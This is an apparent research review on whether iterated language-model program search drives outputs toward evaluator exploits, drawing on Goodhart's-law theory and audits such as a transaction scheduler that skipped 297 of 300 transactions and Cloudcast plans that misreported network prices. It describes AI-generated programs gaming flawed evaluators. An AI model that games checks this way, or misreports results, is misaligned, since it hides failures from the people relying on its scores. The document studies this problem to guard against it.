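A search can move far from its base model and still return what people wanted, as the best circle packings show. Extreme outputs are a problem only if very high scores tend to come from bad solutions. The argument that high scores do tend to come from bad solutions is older than language-model program search.

### The argument from edge instantiation

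In *Edge instantiation*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that for most goals people might write down, the highest-scoring solution is at an extreme of what is possible and looks very unlike what they had in mind. In his example, someone asks an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, with a score that rises as more water touches the inside. The person is thinking of four buckets of water, but flooding the workplace scores higher. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values.

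Simple patches tend to move the problem elsewhere. If a rule forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms, it can build other agents to carry the water. If four buckets earn the full score and extra water earns nothing, the agent can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by repeatedly refilling the cauldron. Yudkowsky expects much less trouble from weaker systems, which search a smaller range of solutions.

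He is writing about strong search in general and doesn't compare kinds of search. *Embedded Agency* (2019) comes closer, with the remark that "typical" outputs avoid this failure while optimising too hard leaves the typical behind. Adding the difference in speed between sampling and iteration gives an argument with three premises:

1. When a goal leaves out something people care about, its highest-scoring solutions are bad in that respect.
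2. At affordable budgets, independent sampling stays close to the base model's ordinary outputs and rarely reaches those solutions.
3. At the same budgets, iterated search does reach them.

If all three hold, the kind of search decides when outputs become extreme.

Whether the premise about flawed goals holds depends on the evaluator. Yudkowsky assumes that human values are too complicated to write down in full, but he accepts that if they were simple enough, the highest-scoring solution would be the one people wanted. Circle packing is a small example of this exception, because the sum of the radii leaves out nothing that matters, so the most extreme valid packing is also the best one. An evaluator for scheduling software is more likely to leave out something that matters.

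Independent sampling can also produce extreme outputs. A thousand draws can make any kind of output at most a thousand times as likely as it is in a single draw, but each draw may be a program that spends minutes optimising its own answer. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about agents: one strongly optimising stage can produce an extreme result even if every other stage would accept something ordinary.

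With the same number of tokens, iteration's advantage over parallel sampling depends on the task. It was clear on the Heilbronn triangle problem but slight on PRISM, the task of scheduling requests to language models.

### What the evaluator's errors contribute

An output's score U is its true value V plus the evaluator's error X, or U = V + X. A search selects outputs using only U, but a high score is useful only to the extent that it comes from V.

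The table shows the average true value of outputs with a given score in three invented cases. In all three, V and X are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the heavy-tailed case, V is normal and the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³. In the bounded case, X is normal and V is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Score | Normal value and error | Heavy-tailed error | Bounded value |
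|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

As before, when the true value and the error are both normal, half of every gain in score is a gain in true value. When the true value is bounded, the search soon finds a right answer, and any further gain in score is error, which wastes computation but does no harm. When the errors are heavy-tailed, the true value of the selected output rises at first and then falls back towards that of an unselected output.

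The number of independent draws needed to reach these scores also differs. About one output in 1.3 trillion scores above 10 when value and error are both normal, compared with about one in 4,500 when errors are heavy-tailed. In this simple model, the heavy tail that makes very high scores nearly worthless also makes them common enough for ordinary best-of-n to find without iteration, so the argument against iteration is weakest in this case. With light tails, a search does need iteration to reach such scores, but much of the extra score may be real.

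Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more general versions of these results. They keep only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold and raise that threshold. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to the base model's average. If the errors' tail falls faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds that when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the true value, score and true value become negatively correlated among the top scorers.

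Both papers take their names from Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In regressional failure, selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors, as in the normal case above. In extremal failure, the search reaches outputs for which the usual relation between score and value no longer holds. In causal failure, score and value are correlated for some reason other than the score causing the value, so raising the score does not raise the value. In adversarial failure, the system being optimised manipulates the measure.

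Extremal failure gives iteration a larger role than the table suggests, because it can occur without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the average and adds normal errors with a variance of 4 to the mediocre outputs in between. The errors average zero at every true value, but the highest scorers are almost all mediocre outputs with large positive errors. Their average true value can't rise above 1, however high the score. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a mediocre output with a true value near 1 needs the smallest error to reach a given score, so the limit should be 1.) A search needs great pressure to reach very high scores here, and those scores are mostly error.

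It isn't clear which case real evaluators resemble. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers by a small Llama model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the rewards were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. They doubt that the errors are independent of quality, because quality should keep rising as selection increases if errors are light-tailed and independent, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Evaluators that run programs can fail more abruptly, since one missing check may let a program's score increase severalfold.

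### Same score, different route

A program found by hill climbing isn't automatically worse than one with the same score found by best-of-n sampling. When best-of-n returns a program that scores 10, it is a random draw from the base model's programs with that score. Its average true value depends on the base model and the score, but not on how many draws it took. An ideal version of multilevel splitting, which keeps the base model's distribution above each threshold, has the same property. Choosing between these two methods therefore affects only the compute needed to reach a given score.

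A language model's edits don't preserve that distribution, so how a search reaches a score can affect the quality of its output. Suppose an evaluator gives longer answers higher scores. Among fresh answers, the long ones may be better because they contain more information. Editing an answer to make it longer can add words without adding information, which is a causal failure. Best-of-n may keep more of the original link between length and quality at the same score. But if most fresh programs above a certain score exploit a flaw, a hill climb that starts from a program without the exploit and improves it without adding one may reach that score more safely.

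Kwa and colleagues give an extreme example of how much the search method can matter. They used an iterated, gradient-guided search that replaced individual tokens to raise Starling's reward. After 1,000 iterations, its best text of 133 tokens had an unimpressive reward of 2.24 and a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. That is about ten nats per token, so the text was probably close to gibberish. Using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Kwa and colleagues note that selecting high-reward answers from the model would raise the reward far more for the same divergence.

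Token replacement is a poor guide to program search, though, because a language model rarely proposes gibberish. The closest large comparison is still by Gao and colleagues, who found that neither reinforcement learning nor best-of-n gave consistently better quality at equal proxy scores.

### The scheduler that skipped 297 transactions

The transaction-scheduling exploit is the most detailed case for testing these ideas on a real evolutionary search. A program must order three workloads of 100 database transactions each so that they finish quickly. Its score is 1,000,000/(1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time the schedule takes. Oved and colleagues explain in *Evolution or Illusion?* that the evaluator checks whether the transactions in a schedule are validly ordered, but not whether the schedule includes every transaction in the workload.

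The table shows the best program from 40 runs of each strategy.

| Strategy | Score | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's program schedules one transaction in each workload and skips the other 99. This closely matches Russell's observation, because the evaluator left the number of transactions unconstrained and the search pushed it almost to zero. The skipping is harder to spot in OpenEvolve's program, which completes two workloads and drops about 45 transactions from the third.

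Independent sampling apparently didn't find AdaEvolve's exploit. In their study of token costs, Oved and colleagues report that AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times the best from 8,000 fresh programs. That puts the best fresh program at about 4,200, below the 4,386 that EvoX scored without an exploit. If one fresh program had used AdaEvolve's exploit, the ratio would have been close to 1.

This is weak evidence for the argument about iteration, because only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the exploit. Those 40 runs produced about 7,700 programs before finding it or finishing, which is about one discovery per 3,800 programs. If fresh programs found it equally often, a batch of 8,000 would miss it about one time in eight. EvoX and OpenEvolve never found this version of the exploit, and at the average rate for all three strategies, the batch would miss it about half the time.

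The timing doesn't fit the idea that pressure builds up over a long run either. AdaEvolve reached essentially its final expected score with 38 runs of 40 rounds, so the two runs that found the exploit had probably done so by round 40. The other 38 runs then wrote about 6,000 more programs without finding it. If each round had been equally likely to produce the exploit, both discoveries would have fallen in the first fifth of the rounds only 4% of the time.

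Something in AdaEvolve's early rounds may have made the exploit more likely than a fresh prompt did. The first 1,600 programs included two discoveries, and at that rate 8,000 fresh programs would have contained about ten. However, choosing the first 40 rounds after seeing the result exaggerates the rate. The earlier programs in the prompt could also have led the model to the exploit without selection.

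The number of independent runs clearly mattered. By these counts, one run had a 5% chance of including the exploit, and three runs had a 15% chance. Oved and colleagues conclude that doing many runs exposed the flaw and that a study with one or three would rarely have found it.

OpenEvolve's partial exploit may be a better candidate for one that built up over several steps. Its best split used all 40 runs and 159 rounds, which suggests that the winning program appeared late. Dropping a transaction can shorten the schedule, so the search could have improved its score by dropping a few at a time. But a single edit could also have dropped all 45, and the published scores don't show which happened.

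Once an exploit existed, selection spread it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got its score. The exploit appeared in roughly one program in thousands across AdaEvolve's runs, so it was over 1,000 times more common in that run.

This spread affects what is left after an audit. Removing one exploit from 8,000 independent programs leaves 7,999 others, but Oved and colleagues had to drop three evolutionary runs completely because the upper part of each archive contained only exploits. The spread doesn't affect whether the search returns an exploit, because best-of-n would also return one that appeared only once.

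*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) also describes the danger that one program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. Its system, Vesper, has a second agent inspect every candidate's code after evaluation. Candidates that the agent flags can't become parents, so an exploit can still appear but shouldn't spread. This protection depends on the quality of the inspecting agent, which is another imperfect evaluator that candidates have to get past.

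### Familiar programs and better evaluators

Skeptics of the argument can point out that language models propose edits that look like programs people write, and tend to return to the same few designs. The best program in a run is often only a handful of edits from the starting one. Such a search may never reach the strange regions Yudkowsky has in mind.

Staying close to familiar code offers less protection than it seems to. A program that schedules only the first transaction can be ordinary code that a beginner could write by mistake. Its score was extreme because of what the evaluator failed to check. The base model's tendencies do influence which mistakes appear. When Oved and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction.

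A second reason for doubt is that people can often repair the evaluator. A check that the schedule includes every transaction removes the scheduling exploit. Circle packing and the Heilbronn triangle problem already had evaluators that validated the output, and none of the 120 winning programs on either task was an exploit. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a database task in which the algorithm may reorder rows and fields but not add or remove any, and the transaction-scheduling evaluator lacked a rule of that kind.

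Yudkowsky would reply that blocking one extreme solution leaves the next one as the new maximum. Cloudcast, the task of planning cheap data broadcasts, gives this some support. Its evaluator accepted plans that delivered no data, which a coverage check can catch. But other plans delivered all the data and misreported the price of the network connections they used. Rerunning the programs that produced these plans gave the same false prices, so the errors could only be found by separately comparing the plans with the real network.

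Cloudcast shows that an evaluator can have several holes, but not that patching them always fails. Oved and colleagues applied their checks after the searches had finished, so they didn't test what a search would find against the repaired evaluator. On transaction scheduling, the best programs that passed the checks scheduled every transaction, so a new search might have found nothing further to exploit. A few good checks may be enough for a closed task with a complete specification. Yudkowsky's conclusion is more plausible for goals such as human happiness, where nobody can list everything the evaluator should check.

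Wide sampling can also find flaws in an evaluator. If one fresh program in 1,000 exploits a flaw, a best-of-1,000 search returns an exploit about 63% of the time. If the evaluator on PRISM had not excluded programs that failed most of the task, 22 of 120 evolutionary runs would have ended with one. Some of these programs served as few as 2% of the requests. Mistakes this common shouldn't take a long search to find, although the published audit doesn't report how often fresh programs made them.

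Many long runs also gain little after the first few rounds. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) evolved programs that help a planner find the shortest solution to a problem. In every domain, most of the improvement came in the first five of 100 rounds. If real searches stop improving this early, they may never build enough selection pressure to reach an extreme output.

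But an early plateau is only limited reassurance. In the same runs, the best program appeared at round 50 or later in all but one domain, and in two domains it appeared at rounds 90 and 99. Those late gains were useful refinements, not exploits, but a search can just as easily find a flaw in the evaluator late in a run.

### Tests that measure real quality

To show that iteration itself makes outputs bad, an experiment has to raise selection pressure at run time and measure true quality separately from the score. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do part of this.

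*OProver* (2026) studies formal theorem proving, in which software can check every step of a proof. It divides a fixed budget between R rounds of refinement and independent samples within each round. At medium and large budgets, 16 rounds usually worked best, but on the hardest benchmark, adding rounds stopped helping after eight. Each doubling of the budget added less than the one before. Because a valid proof is the goal itself, the gains from more rounds were real successes. The experiment can't show what happens when the evaluator is wrong.

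*(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) tested search with imperfect evaluators in image generation. It ran a nine-step beam search with each of eight evaluators, such as models of human preference and measures of how well a picture fits its caption, then scored the results on the other evaluators' measures. Search with each evaluator did best on that evaluator's own measure, which suggests that the search was partly fitting the evaluator's quirks. But search with any of them gave better scores across the measures than generating images without search. Combining all eight gave the best average ranking.

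That is evidence that iterated search doesn't always ruin quality quickly. But nine steps is a short search, and the other evaluators are also proxies, which may share errors with the one guiding the search.

*Let the Barbarians In* used a longer search on a problem with hard constraints. The task was to finish computing jobs before a deadline as cheaply as possible, using discounted cloud machines that can become unavailable at any time. The system GEPA ran for 100 rounds with Gemini 3.0, and its evaluator rejected any policy that missed a deadline. The search scored policies on 30% of the recorded workloads. On the full set, the best policy saved 6% more on average than the best published one, and up to 35% more on individual workloads.

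Most of that final test used workloads that the search hadn't scored, so the gain is unlikely to be pure overfitting. But the same simulator produced the scores in both the search and the final test, and any flaw in it would inflate both. The experiment also had no independent-sampling arm.

Results on private tests have been less reassuring. In the 30 programming-contest runs that Pelleriti and colleagues rescored, as many got worse as improved. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) argues that value errors accumulate with depth in trees of partial answers. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats best-of-n as the special case with a depth of one.

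None of these studies compares independent sampling with iterated search at the same proxy score, using an evaluator with a known flaw and a separate measure of true quality. Such a comparison would show whether the search method affects true quality at a given proxy score, or only how much search it takes to reach that score. It would need dozens of runs per method, because an exploit that appears in two runs out of 40 is easy to miss. Transaction scheduling would be a practical first test, since the flawed evaluator and the missing check are both known. Researchers could then repair the evaluator and repeat the searches to test Yudkowsky's claim that the next maximum is just as bad.
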